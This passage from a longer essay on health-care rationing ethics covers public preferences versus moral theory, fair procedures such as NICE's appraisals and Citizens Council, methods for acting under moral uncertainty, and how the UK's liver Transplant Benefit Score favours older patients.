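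Savulescu agrees that preferences are not enough, but replies that moral theory is not enough either. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, and policies in a democracy need some connection with what the public thinks. He proposes collective reflective equilibrium, which extends the method that Persad and colleagues used for their complete lives system. Researchers use surveys, interviews or citizens' juries to find out what the public prefers. They then compare these preferences with a wide range of ethical theories, and revise the preferences or the theories until they fit. A preference that no plausible theory supports would not become policy just because it is popular.

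Savulescu's clearest example is Taurek's choice between saving one person and saving five. In one of his surveys, only two of 109 people would toss a coin, and the rest would save the five. Utilitarianism supports the majority, and so does a veil of ignorance, because someone who might be any of the six has a five in six chance of living if the rescuers save the five, but one in two if they toss a coin. Savulescu concludes that saving the greater number is a highly plausible policy.

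The conclusion may well be right, but the two theories don't support it independently. Savulescu's chooser wants the best chance of survival, which makes this argument close to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism, so the two theories agree largely because they rest on the same reasoning. Agreement from a theory with a different starting point, such as Scanlon's, would be stronger evidence.

The method gives less help with disability. Savulescu thinks permanent unconsciousness clearly should count when doctors allocate organs. For blindness, deafness and paralysis, he sees a strong argument for equal consideration, because people who have adapted to these conditions report being as happy as others. Here he would set aside at least part of what the public prefers. That seems right, but a supporter of public quality weights could reply that we should revise the theory instead. Savulescu admits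 it is not clear how to decide between revising the theory and setting aside the public's preferences, and in a case like this the answer depends on that decision.

In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) proposes collecting triage decisions from lay people and professionals around the world, partly to guide medical AI. The data could show which preferences are widespread, which are local, and whether doctors share them, but not which preferences should guide rationing. If the data showed a widespread preference against disabled patients, someone would still have to decide whether to act on it.

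Savulescu has also tried to combine several values into a usable rule. For ventilators, he and Wilkinson first consider how much treatment improves a patient's chance of survival and how long the patient would need the machine. If treatment saves 80% of one group and 20% of another, treating ten people saves eight in the first group and two in the second. A ventilator can treat three patients who need it for two weeks each in the time it takes to treat one who needs it for six. Later steps are optional, and might use a lottery, QALYs, age or personal responsibility. A country whose public favours the young, for example, could use age.

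Ranking the considerations, as Sweden did, avoids some of the weighting, but someone still has to decide how close two patients' chances must be before the next step applies. Savulescu's surveys suggest one answer, since many more people chose to toss a coin when the chances of survival were as close as 49% and 51%. In many of these cases, though, a substantial minority still wanted to save the patient with the better chance.

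## Can a fair procedure settle what principles cannot?

Under Savulescu's method, someone must still decide how much public preferences should count, just as Oregon and NICE had to choose their own weights. Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how such people should decide. They start from the view, explained in *Accountability for reasonableness*, that we probably do not agree on any principles that could resolve disputes about rationing, so we need a process that people can accept as fair.

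Suppose two members of a hospital board disagree about whether to hold a lottery between Alice and Betty for the heart. Both know the facts, and both want a solution they can justify to everyone. Neither can prove the other wrong, but the heart will be useless if they argue too long. The member who loses the vote can have good reason to accept the result if the board listened to her, explained its decision publicly and would reconsider its policy for later patients. The decision is then legitimate, meaning that the board had the right to make it and that people who disagree should normally go along with it.

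Daniels and Sabin call their version of such a process accountability for reasonableness. It has four conditions: publicity, relevance, appeals and revision, and enforcement.

### A cancer drug and the four conditions

Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs, usually caused by exposure to asbestos, often at work. Most patients live for only about a year. In 2008 NICE considered whether the NHS should add the drug pemetrexed to an older one, a change that gave patients about three more months. Shah, Cookson and colleagues (2011) report in *NICE’s social value judgements about equity in health and health care* that the estimated cost was £34,500 per QALY, above NICE's normal limit of £30,000. The committee thought this estimate probably understated the gain in quality of life and overstated the cost, and it recommended the drug.

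The publicity condition requires a body to publish its decisions and the reasons for them. NICE published the committee's reasoning, including a remark that exposure to asbestos at work causes the disease.

Under the relevance condition, fair-minded people must be able to accept the reasons as relevant to meeting a population's health needs with limited money, though they need not agree that any reason is decisive. An error in the cost estimate clearly qualifies. Workers' exposure to asbestos is a more doubtful reason. Someone might think society owes something to workers it failed to protect, but NICE's stated policy was to ignore what had caused a patient's illness.

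The third condition requires a way to challenge and revise decisions. Birmingham East and North Primary Care Trust, a local NHS body that would have to pay for the drug, appealed. It argued that the committee seemed to have given weight to the cause of the disease, which could discriminate against other patients and, because most of the exposed workers were men, against women. The appeal panel dismissed this objection after hearing that the committee had noted the cause but had not relied on it. The trust presumably wanted to protect its budget, but its appeal also represented the interests of the patients whose care that budget would otherwise pay for.

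The enforcement condition requires someone to make sure that the body meets the other three conditions. A private insurer might only promise to meet them, whereas NICE is a public body that works under directions from the health secretary.

NICE seems to have met all four conditions, but a committee that refused the drug could have met them too. It could have published the same figure and said that it saw no good reason to exceed the limit. The appeal also depended on whether a fact the committee had mentioned had influenced its decision, which outsiders could not check.

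### Too many relevant reasons

In *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, Badano (2017) objects that the relevance condition excludes too little, because almost anything has some bearing on value for money in health care. NICE's committees could weigh cost-effectiveness against severity, innovation, the end of life, social disadvantage, childhood and the views of interested parties, and in 2014 NICE proposed adding benefits to wider society. The four conditions do not determine how to weigh these considerations, so committee members must rely on intuitions they cannot fully explain to others. Badano worries that a committee could give in to a drug company or a newspaper campaign and present the result as its own judgment.

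Badano's example is the breast cancer drug Herceptin, which was already available to patients with advanced cancer. In 2005 trials suggested that it also helped patients at an early stage of the disease. Newspapers and patient groups demanded it before regulators had assessed its safety for early cancer. The health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said she wanted to see it in widespread use, and met the staff of a local trust that was refusing to bypass the licensing process. The trust then changed its decision.

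This shows how strong the pressure can be, but it is weak evidence against accountability for reasonableness, because the trusts were deciding before NICE had assessed the drug. Badano also agrees that publicity helps, since no official would admit to funding a drug to please its manufacturer. The objection has more force in close cases like pemetrexed, where a committee could give respectable reasons for either answer.

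Other critics think the relevance condition excludes too much. *The ethical canary* mentions complaints that the condition disregards reasons based on religious faith. The paper adds that people also disagree about what a fair procedure requires, so using one does not avoid moral disagreement altogether.

Badano's remedy is a stricter test based on public reason, the idea that people who make binding decisions for others should rely on reasons every reasonable person can accept. Daniels and Sabin ask only that others can see a reason as relevant, while Badano wants decision-makers to look for reasons that others can fully accept. Because any rationing decision disappoints somebody, in practice decision-makers would compare patients two at a time and choose the option least unacceptable to the person with the most reason to object. They would generally not add up benefits to different people.

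Suppose pemetrexed gives one patient a quarter of a QALY, at a cost of about £8,600 (£34,500 per QALY). If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £13,000, the same money would buy other patients about two-thirds of a QALY. If that loss were spread evenly over 66 people, each would lose the equivalent of about four days in full health. None of them would have nearly as strong a complaint as the dying patient, so the NHS should pay. If the whole loss fell on one person, that person might have the stronger complaint. Decision-makers would therefore need to know who loses and by how much, but NICE does not know what care its recommendations displace (Charlton, 2021, *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*).

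Badano (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy, Public Reason and the Allocation of Clinical Care Resources*, found that only four of the commonly proposed values are consistent with public reason: priority to the worst off, ability to benefit, the special importance of clinical care, and cost. Innovation, rarity, personal responsibility and fair chances of treatment do not meet this standard.

A shorter list gives lobbyists fewer arguments to choose from. But it still includes priority to the worst off and ability to benefit, the two values that conflicted when Daniels asked people about treatments A and B, and someone still has to weigh them. The test also takes sides in disputes that seem reasonable. Alice could no longer appeal to fair chances to get her lottery, and a utilitarian could not defend saving five people rather than one by saying that five deaths are worse. Badano notes that some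 theories of this kind would allow aggregation when the smaller claims are serious enough. That is Voorhoeve's view, and it brings back the problem of deciding which claims are serious enough.

### When fair bodies disagree

Two health services could meet all four conditions and reach opposite decisions about pemetrexed. Daniels accepts this. If justice permits several answers, one region may pay for the drug and its neighbour may refuse, without either acting unfairly. A patient in the region that refuses will find that hard to accept, but she could make the same complaint under any system that lets communities set their own priorities.

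A single body that treats similar cases differently is harder to defend. Charlton argues that NICE may be doing this with its higher limits for very rare diseases. A separate programme for these diseases began in 2013, and by 2021 NICE had assessed 13 drugs and recommended all of them. Charlton estimates that for each QALY gained at those limits, other patients lose between 6 and 60 QALYs. Drugs for diseases that are rare, but not rare enough for the programme, get no special treatment.

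NICE has mentioned the practical difficulties of developing these drugs and the vulnerability of very small patient groups. Charlton finds no full explanation of why these reasons justify such a large exception for those groups and none for patients whose diseases are slightly too common to qualify. If Charlton is right, NICE has not met the publicity condition, and the excluded patients have no stated reason to challenge.

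### When a fair process gets the wrong result

Even a process that meets every condition can produce a decision that seems unjust. This is part of what Daniels called the democracy problem, the fourth of his unsolved problems. He asked when we must rely on a fair democratic process as the only way to determine what a fair rationing outcome is. If we don't always have to, we can sometimes judge a result wrong even though the process was fair.

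If nobody cheats in a lottery, the result is fair whoever wins, because nobody had a better claim to the prize beforehand. In a criminal trial, however, a careful jury can convict an innocent man, because whether he committed the crime does not depend on the verdict. If rationing is like a lottery, a disappointed patient can complain only about how the committee reached its decision, but if it is like a trial, she can accept the committee's right to decide and still argue that it decided wrongly.

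Daniels thinks justice requires health care to protect people's opportunities, so no procedure could make it fair to refuse someone treatment because of race. But he also thinks this principle is too general to settle most conflicts about priorities, so he relies on a fair process for those. *Just Caring*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Leonard Fleck, describes a similar view. Fleck holds that democratic decisions about rationing must respect "constitutional" principles of justice, which allow many different decisions.

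On this view, a court or government should overturn a decision that violates one of the basic principles, but someone who merely thinks that a committee gave severity too little weight should accept the decision for now and argue for a different weight next time.

People also disagree about what the basic principles forbid. Suppose a citizens' panel, after careful discussion, gave non-disabled patients priority for ventilators, as many people in Savulescu's surveys would. *Moral and Social Values in Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes* argues that a process meant to deliberate about moral values cannot simply accept a widely held value that lacks moral justification. That seems right, but defenders and critics of QALYs would disagree about whether this preference is justified. The federal government settled such a dispute when it refused Oregon's first plan, but that was also a procedure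 that could have gone wrong. Keeping decisions open to revision offers some protection, but not to patients who die before a decision is revised.

### The Citizens Council

Daniels and Sabin's conditions allow the public to see and challenge decisions, but do not require the public to help make them. NICE set up a Citizens Council in 2002 to advise it on social values. Its 30 members were chosen to reflect the population of England and Wales and served for three years. The BMJ reported that NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, wanted genuinely lay people and would exclude doctors, nurses and representatives of patient groups and lobbying organisations. The chief executive of the Patients Association called the council a token gesture. Rawlins later wrote that NICE's advisers could judge the science but had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values".

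The NICE Citizens Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) describes a three-day meeting of 26 members. NICE asked them whether its committees should take the severity of a disease into account. If so, the committees could build severity into the QALY calculation or consider it alongside the evidence on costs and benefits.

| | First day | Last day, first vote | Last day, final vote |
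|---|---|---|---|
| Should severity count? | 20 yes, 3 no, 3 unsure | 23 yes, 3 no | 24 yes, 2 no |
| How should it count? (those voting yes) | 5 in the QALY, 6 alongside it, 9 undecided | 22 alongside it, 1 abstained | 24 alongside it |

Between the votes, the members questioned economists, patient representatives and NICE staff. They also filled in the questionnaire that NICE used to measure quality of life. One member, a wheelchair user who plainly enjoyed life, got a score below zero, which meant her health was rated as worse than being dead. Others worried that weighting the QALY would make it harder to understand, and might count severity twice, because the quality weights already reflect how bad an illness is. The three who voted no on the last morning objected, among other things, that setting priorities by quality of life could disadvantage disabled people.

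The discussion changed opinions about the method much more than about the principle. Support for counting severity rose only from 20 to 24, while a group that had been split or undecided about how to count it became unanimous. It is difficult to know how much of this came from members persuading each other, because several of the invited experts were sceptical about weighting the QALY and no second group heard different speakers.

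The agreement also left the hardest questions open. The members never settled on a definition of severity, though they listed things it should cover, including life expectancy, distance from perfect health, side effects and stigma. They left the committees to decide how much severity should count, so in effect they agreed partly by not choosing a number. Daniels might not object to that. In the National Academies' *Summarizing Population Health* (1998), he argued against building moral weights into measures of health, and said the aim should be to better inform the people making the decisions.

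On other questions the council stayed divided. In the NICE Citizens Council's *Rule of rescue* (2006), 21 of 27 members said that NICE should sometimes make an exception to save people in imminent danger of death. The other six said that the NHS has no duty to save life at any cost and has duties to groups as well as individuals. The council's *Departing from the threshold*, about when to approve treatments that cost more than the usual limit, reports a "spectrum of opinion" about which other factors should count and how much.

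NICE did not always take the council's advice. In 2008 it declined to adopt a rule of rescue, despite the 21 votes in favour, because its committees also had to consider anonymous patients who might have nobody to argue for them. NICE gave this good reason publicly, as Daniels and Sabin would want. But NICE also says it has no special legitimacy to impose its own values, so it needs to explain why it can overrule a large majority of the people it asked.

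NICE moved in stages away from the council's advice on severity. Less than a year after the meeting, it introduced an end-of-life rule, under which committees considered how much extra weight a treatment would need to meet the normal limit. Shah and colleagues report that one kidney cancer drug needed 70% more weight, and NICE recommended it. The committees still had to judge whether that much extra weight was justified.

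The council seems to have stopped meeting. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* found no evidence of a meeting after 2015. It reports that in December 2020 NICE proposed a more flexible process, provisionally called NICE Listens, for use when needed. In 2022 NICE adopted fixed severity weights, the option that nobody on the council had supported in the final vote. Advice from 26 people should not bind NICE for ever, but their vote does not support the weights it now uses.

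## Why do the values stay unsettled, and how can one decide meanwhile?

NICE chose its severity weight of 1.7 to match the cost of an older rule. A fair procedure could have given NICE the right to choose a number, but it could not have shown that the number was correct. There are four main explanations for why nobody can show this. The right weight may exist, but nobody has found it yet. There may be no exact rate at which to trade one value against another. General principles may not imply a specific weight until someone works out what they require in a particular kind of case. Or there may be no fact to find, because people are only expressing attitudes or defending interests. An official who has to set a weight next month should act differently depending on which explanation is true.

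### Answers that nobody has found

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a severity weight could be wrong in much the same way as an estimate of survival. Daniels leaves room for this view, since he claims only that the rationing problems are unsolved, not that they are unsolvable.

The way people argue about morality gives this view some support. Daniels contrasts moral disagreement with a group's choice between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. If most people want chocolate, the others are disappointed but not mistaken. Someone who changes her mind because of a good moral argument may be embarrassed, but she should also be grateful that it saved her from doing wrong, and her gratitude makes sense only if she could have been wrong. There has also been some progress, since few people would now give someone a dialysis place because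 he goes to church.

If people who knew all the facts and arguments still disagreed after long discussion, that would count against realism, though not decisively, because hard problems can take a long time to solve. Precision is a more serious difficulty, because no argument seems able to establish one exact weight. A realist could reply that the truth is itself imprecise, and that any weight between, say, 1.5 and 3 is acceptable. There would then still be moral facts, but they would not provide the complete rule that a derivation was supposed to produce. The reply also leads to the second explanation.

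### Values with no exact exchange rate

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang both think that some values are incommensurable. We can often still rank two things without a unit that measures both, as Chang points out in *Hard Choices*. For example, saving a life is better than curing a hangnail. Ranking is difficult when two options are very different in kind and neither is clearly better.

Herlitz (2023), in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, describes two ways to spend a health budget. Plan 1 produces 30,000 QALYs and scores 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well it meets the most serious needs. Plan 2 produces 20,000 QALYs and scores 0.7. (Even the scale for need requires a choice. Herlitz adapts it from a measure of poverty, which raises each person's shortfall to some power. If the power is 1, someone who loses 90% of a healthy life counts 1.8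 times as much as someone who loses half. If it is 2, that person counts 3.24 times as much.)

Suppose we think carefully and cannot say that either plan is better. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good, but Chang's small-improvement argument suggests otherwise:

- Neither plan is better than the other.
- Plan 1+, which is Plan 1 with one extra QALY, is better than Plan 1.
- Plan 1+ is not better than Plan 2.
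- If Plans 1 and 2 were equally good, anything better than Plan 1 would also be better than Plan 2. Plan 1+ is not better than Plan 2, so the two plans are not equally good.

In a real tie, a small improvement to either option settles the choice. If two boxes each hold 1,000 doses of the same vaccine, adding one dose to either box makes it the better one to take. But one more QALY on top of 30,000 does not seem to settle the choice. Herlitz also imagines an official with $1 billion to spend, who discovers that one of two very different plans would leave enough money to help one man avoid becoming nearsighted. It would be strange to choose between the plans on that basis.

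Raz thinks options like these are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. On either view, it is not a mistake to choose Plan 1 or Plan 2.

The third step of the argument is the most doubtful. Someone who does not know how many QALYs a serious need is worth will be just as unsure after one QALY is added, and so would hesitate between Plan 1+ and Plan 2 even if one of them were better. Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems impossible. A patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches might judge that neither is less painful, and that a slightly milder headache would not change this. She is the authority on how much things hurt her, so she is not missing a fact about which is less painful.

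That is a good reply for pain, but officials who divide a budget have no such authority over what is fair to other people. Chang says we need only be certain enough to act, as when we decide not to go home to check the lights. But she also says we need more confidence when the stakes are higher, and in rationing they are very high. The small-improvement argument therefore shows that the plans are not obviously tied, but it does not rule out an answer that nobody knows.

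A convincing argument for one exact exchange rate would count against incommensurability. Fumagalli argues that defenders of incommensurability must show that comparing patients' claims is impossible, not just difficult or costly, and that they have not shown such cases are common. Such cases may be more common in budgeting than at the bedside. Herlitz notes that a budget can be divided in countless ways, and that the plans left after officials reject the obviously bad ones are the hardest to compare.

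### Principles that need filling in

In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan explains and criticises the philosopher Henry Richardson's different account of how general principles work. When two principles conflict, people usually try to deduce an answer from one of them or weigh one against the other. Richardson thinks deduction rarely works and weighing by intuition is arbitrary. He proposes specifying the principles instead, by adding clauses about who should do what, when, how and to whom. Anything that satisfies the new rule must also satisfy the original principle, and the added clauses must be relevant to that principle. For example, "respect autonomy" might become a rule that doctors should follow the advance instructions of patients who can no longer decide for themselves.

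"Give priority to the worst off" could become a rule that livers go first to the youngest patients, or to those who will die soonest. If Richardson is right, attempts to derive a rule from the principle fail because it does not yet specify what "worst off" means fully enough to imply one.

This fits what happened when public bodies started with principles. NICE's Citizens Council agreed that severity should count but disagreed about what severity is, and Norwegian hospitals differed over who belonged in the second priority group.

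But the principle does not determine which of the two liver rules to adopt. The ethicist Robert Veatch suspects that people who specify principles have already ranked them, at least for the case at hand. That seems right here, because whoever prefers the first rule has decided that past years matter more than present danger. Furlan also doubts that a rule can change the original principle's content and still stay true to it, as Richardson wants. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that any rule in ordinary language leaves some cases open, so adding clauses may never settle every case.

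Richardson's account would look much weaker if someone showed that a principle allows only one specification. For example, if someone proved that concern for the worst off must be about whole lives, deduction would be possible again.

If the account is right, health care needs separate rules for livers, intensive-care beds and new drugs, revised when new cases expose gaps, rather than one rule for everything. Writing and revising these rules still requires judgement, but Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, denies that the result is therefore arbitrary, as long as the judgement stays within what the principles demand. That is a fair defence of each competing rule for allocating livers, but it does not help a hospital choose between them.

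### Attitudes and interests

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of the kind realists believe in. On one version, a person who says the sickest should come first is expressing concern for them, and someone who disagrees has different concerns. A more cynical explanation of the disagreement is that people support whatever benefits them.

Surveys provide some evidence for both. Daniels reports that Erik Nord, who developed the person trade-off method, found systematic differences in how groups of Norwegians would set priorities, some of them along party lines. People also gave higher answers when researchers began by asking about a large number of patients. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, researchers have moved away from strictly rationalist accounts of moral judgement, giving a larger role to unconscious or heuristic judgements.

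None of this shows that there are no moral facts. Supporters of different parties also disagree about economic forecasts, and the first number people hear affects their guesses about quantities such as a city's population, even though these questions have factual answers. The findings give more reason to distrust survey answers than to doubt that there are moral facts.

The cynical explanation is easier to test, because it predicts that people's views will change when their interests do. If many 70-year-olds still supported priority for the young when they needed intensive care themselves, that would count against it. The other version is harder to test because, if an argument persuades someone, a realist can say she has seen the truth and an anti-realist can say it changed her attitudes.

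It seems likely that there is a right answer to whether a patient's wealth should count, and less likely that there is one to whether a severity weight should be 1.7 or 1.8. So a health service does not have to choose a single explanation for why all these values stay unsettled, but it does have to decide how to treat the question it currently faces.

### Acting on two moral views at once

Suppose an official thinks there is a right answer but does not know what it is. She is 60% confident that the health service should maximise QALYs, and 40% confident that a QALY should count three times as much when it goes to the sicker of two groups. In the earlier choice between treatment A (200 QALYs for the sicker group) and treatment B (300 for the other group), the first view favours B and the second favours A.

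She could simply follow the view she finds more likely and choose B. But this would ignore how much more strongly the second view might favour A. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend an approach that takes this into account, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view supports it. The official multiplies the choiceworthiness of an option on each view by her confidence in that view, and adds the results:

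Expected choiceworthiness = 0.6 × choiceworthiness on the first view + 0.4 × choiceworthiness on the second view

For A this gives 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 600, or 360. For B it gives 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 300, or 300. So she should choose A.

This calculation assumes that a QALY for the less sick group has the same value on both views, and that a QALY for the sicker group is worth more on the second view. She could instead assume that a QALY for the sicker group has the same value on both, and that a QALY for the less sick group is worth less on the second. The second view's scores are then 200 for A and only 100 for B, and B wins overall. She could also treat the gap between A and B as equally important on both views, by scoring the better treatment on each view 1 and the other 0.

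| What the two views have in common | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a QALY for the less sick group | 360 | 300 | A |
| The value of a QALY for the sicker group | 200 | 220 | B |
| The size of the gap between A and B | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |

Only the comparison between the two views' scales changes from row to row. Her confidence in each view stays the same, and so does the treatment that ranks higher under each. Neither view includes a way to compare the scales, so she has replaced her uncertainty about how much severity should count with uncertainty about how to make that comparison. The method is still useful when one treatment wins on every reasonable comparison. It is less useful in close cases, and it is hard to apply to someone like Taurek, who denies that we should add up benefits at all.

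Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. The official's parliament would have 60 delegates for maximising QALYs and 40 for giving priority to the sicker group. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 would win every vote. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer a system in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, which gives the minority something to bargain with.

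Suppose the delegates must also choose between two screening programmes, C and D. The maximisers prefer C by 500 QALYs. The other delegates prefer D, but only by 50 on their own scale. Without a deal, the maximisers have a 60% chance of getting their way on each decision, so on average they can expect 0.6 × (100 + 500), or 360. The minority can expect 0.4 × (300 + 50), or 140. If they agree to choose A and C, each side wins the decision it cares about more. The maximisers get 500 and the minority gets 300, so both do better.

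The two sides could make this deal without comparing their scales, because each only had to know which decision mattered more to it. If the choice between A and B were the only decision, however, there would be nothing to trade, and chance would decide. The outcome also depends on the rules of the parliament. Bostrom called the idea a metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, consider the idea so underspecified that its recommendations are largely unclear, and use bargaining theory to make it more precise.

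### Choosing within a permissible range

Suppose the official thinks there is no exact answer, and that any severity weight from 1.5 to 3 is defensible. Treatment A's 200 QALYs are then worth between 300 and 600 QALYs for the less sick group. A is clearly better than a treatment that gives that group 250 QALYs and clearly worse than one that gives it 700. If the alternative gives 400, neither treatment is better. Adding one QALY to A raises its range to between 301.5 and 603, which still includes 400, so neither is better even then, as in the small-improvement argument.

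The economist Amartya Sen calls an option maximal if no available option is better. On Herlitz's reading, Sen would let the official choose any maximal option. Persad and colleagues would allow a lottery in such cases. Herlitz thinks a decision affecting so many people needs a further reason, partly because officials' prejudices might otherwise determine it.

There is also a practical reason to want more guidance. Suppose the north of a country must choose between A, which gives the sicker group 200 QALYs, and a treatment that gives the less sick group 400. The south has the same choice, except that its version of A gives 201 QALYs. Both regions may choose either treatment. If the north picks A and the south does not, the country gets 200 QALYs for the sicker group and 400 for the less sick group. If they had swapped choices, the sicker group would have got 201 and the less sick group would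 still have got 400. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, calls this kind of loss value leakage. The loss here is tiny, but a health service makes thousands of decisions, so such losses could add up.

A single weight would prevent the leak, because no weight would lead the north to choose A and the south to reject the better version of it. If both regions use 2.5, both choose A, and if both use 1.8, neither does. Herlitz objects that any such weight misrepresents the values, because it ranks treatments that have no true ranking, and that nothing makes one defensible weight better than another. But a health service could avoid misrepresenting the values by saying openly that it chose 2 from a range of defensible weights for consistency. People accept a voting age of 18 in the same way, without believing that anything important changes at that age.

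To choose the weight, Herlitz adapts Chang's idea that when our reasons leave two options on a par, we can create a new reason by committing ourselves to one of them. Someone who could be a lawyer or a philosopher might commit to financial security and so have most reason to choose law. In Herlitz's version, a society could commit itself to solidarity with the weak, for example, and use that commitment to choose among the permissible plans, but not to justify a clearly worse one. The commitment would have to come from a public debate in which people knew what they were deciding, and Herlitz says an ordinary general election is not enough. By that standard, Britain's new cost-effectiveness threshold probably does not qualify either.

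Even a real commitment can lead to inconsistent decisions. Herlitz (2019) warns that this can happen when a second criterion is added and the set of options changes. Suppose a society commits to whichever permissible plan is simplest to run. Plan 1 is the simplest, followed by Plan 2 and then Plan 1+. If all three are available, Plan 1+ rules out Plan 1, and the society chooses Plan 2. If Plan 1+ is withdrawn, Plan 1 becomes permissible and the society chooses it instead. The choice therefore depends on a plan that nobody was going to use, as it did with Beth's vial. A commitment to a particular weight avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer it.

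### Agreeing on the result but not the reasons

If values stay unsettled because people disagree, a committee may not need to decide which moral view is right. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes how judges with different philosophies decide cases together. They often reach what Sunstein calls incompletely theorised agreements, which cover the result and a modest explanation of it but not any deeper theory. People can agree to protect endangered species, for example, for different reasons: some value nature, some want stable ecosystems and others hope for new medicines. Sunstein thinks such agreements suit groups that have little time and must keep working together, and that avoiding unnecessary attacks on people's deepest beliefs shows them respect.

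Suppose three members of a hospital committee must give the last ventilator either to a woman of 30 who would live another 50 years or to a man of 85 who would live another two. One member wants to maximise QALYs, one believes in a fair innings, and one wants to save the most years of life. All three can choose the woman and record as their reason that she is much younger and has much more to gain. If the next choice is between a woman of 30 who would live three more years and a man of 85 who would live eight, the fair innings member will choose the woman and the other two will choose the man. The recorded reason doesn't settle this case, because the woman is younger but has less to gain. Sunstein would let the committee move to a more general principle when it has to, but its members disagree about which general principle is right.

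Groups can also agree on a principle and leave its application open. Sunstein gives the example of legislators who require regulations to be "reasonable" and leave officials to work out what that means. The Citizens Council did much the same when it told NICE to consider severity without saying how much weight to give it. This kind of agreement is easier to reach, but it leaves the hard part to people who were not in the discussion.

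A third possibility is to agree on a starting point. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer on why the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of working out what each crime deserved. "We couldn't," he said, because there were good arguments for opposite conclusions. NICE similarly based its first official threshold on its committees' past decisions. People with very different views can accept such a starting point, but it preserves any unfairness in the earlier decisions.

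The Seattle committee also agreed on results, but its members had no common explanation they could have given the three candidates they turned down, whereas Sunstein's judges normally have to give one.

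## How do organ-offering scores turn values into numbers?

Unlike the Seattle committee, a transplant service that ranks patients by formula can always explain its choice by pointing to the score. But people still have to decide what the score measures and over how many years. Britain's liver scheme was supposed to favour whoever would gain the most life, but the decision to look only five years ahead moved livers from younger patients to older ones.

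### How the British liver score works

NHS Blood and Transplant manages organ donation in the UK. Until 2018 it offered most livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient mainly by need. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group began looking in 2013 for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

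Those two aims can conflict, because the choice that saves the most lives may not save the most years of life. Results also depend on when the count of survival begins. A service that counted only from the day of the transplant could improve its results by choosing healthier patients, since people who died waiting would not appear in the figures. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that Britain judges its scheme on survival from registration, which includes those deaths.

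Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), who include developers of the scheme, explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how they chose a rule. They used records of past patients to build two statistical models. One predicts how long a patient will survive on the list without a transplant, and the other predicts how long the patient will survive after receiving a particular liver. They then simulated what would have happened to a different group of patients under rules based on the first model, the second, or the difference between them. They judged the difference best on deaths and years of life, and in March 2018 it became the Transplant Benefit Score:

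Score = predicted days alive in the next five years with this liver − predicted days alive in the next five years without a transplant

For each liver, software scores every eligible patient using 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood test results and any tumours, and six facts about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

The scheme combines a score for predicted benefit with urgency, a queue and a lottery. The most urgent patients come first, in order of registration, followed by several small groups such as children with a rare liver cancer. Most other patients are ranked by score, but those with certain less typical conditions have a separate list, ordered by waiting time. When a liver gets past the priority groups, the software picks one of these two lists at random, with a 90% chance of using the score and a 10% chance of using the queue. Those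 chances reflect each group's share of new registrations. If two scores are equal to five decimal places, the patient with the lower registration number comes first, so no two patients on a list are left unranked.

All this applies mainly to donation after brain-stem death. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to a regional centre, whose doctors choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports 6,623 liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Excluding the first wave of COVID-19, 2,389 livers went to patients selected by the score.

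### Why looking five years ahead favours older patients

Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old both need a new liver. The numbers below are invented, but the five-year figures are close to what the score typically predicts.

| Average years of life | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Whole life, with a transplant | 30 | 13 |
| Whole life, without one | 4 | 1 |
| **Gain over a whole life** | **26** | **12** |
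| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Next five years, without one | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| **Gain over five years** | **2.0** | **3.7** |

The older patient gets nearly twice the score, even though the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a liver transplant, whatever their age, so predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same for everyone. Predicted survival without one varies much more. Younger people usually survive longer with a failing liver, which lowers their score, and the decades they would live after the fifth year add nothing to it.

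Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, tested the score on 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit. They combined the patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data for the other inputs. UKELD, in the table, is the older British measure of liver disease severity.

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
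|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the older measure, but the older group scored almost twice as high. A patient normally needs a UKELD score of at least 49 to join the list. Some older patients could get a benefit score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD score below that minimum, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60 to do so. The American and continental European scores the team used for comparison did not rank patients by age.

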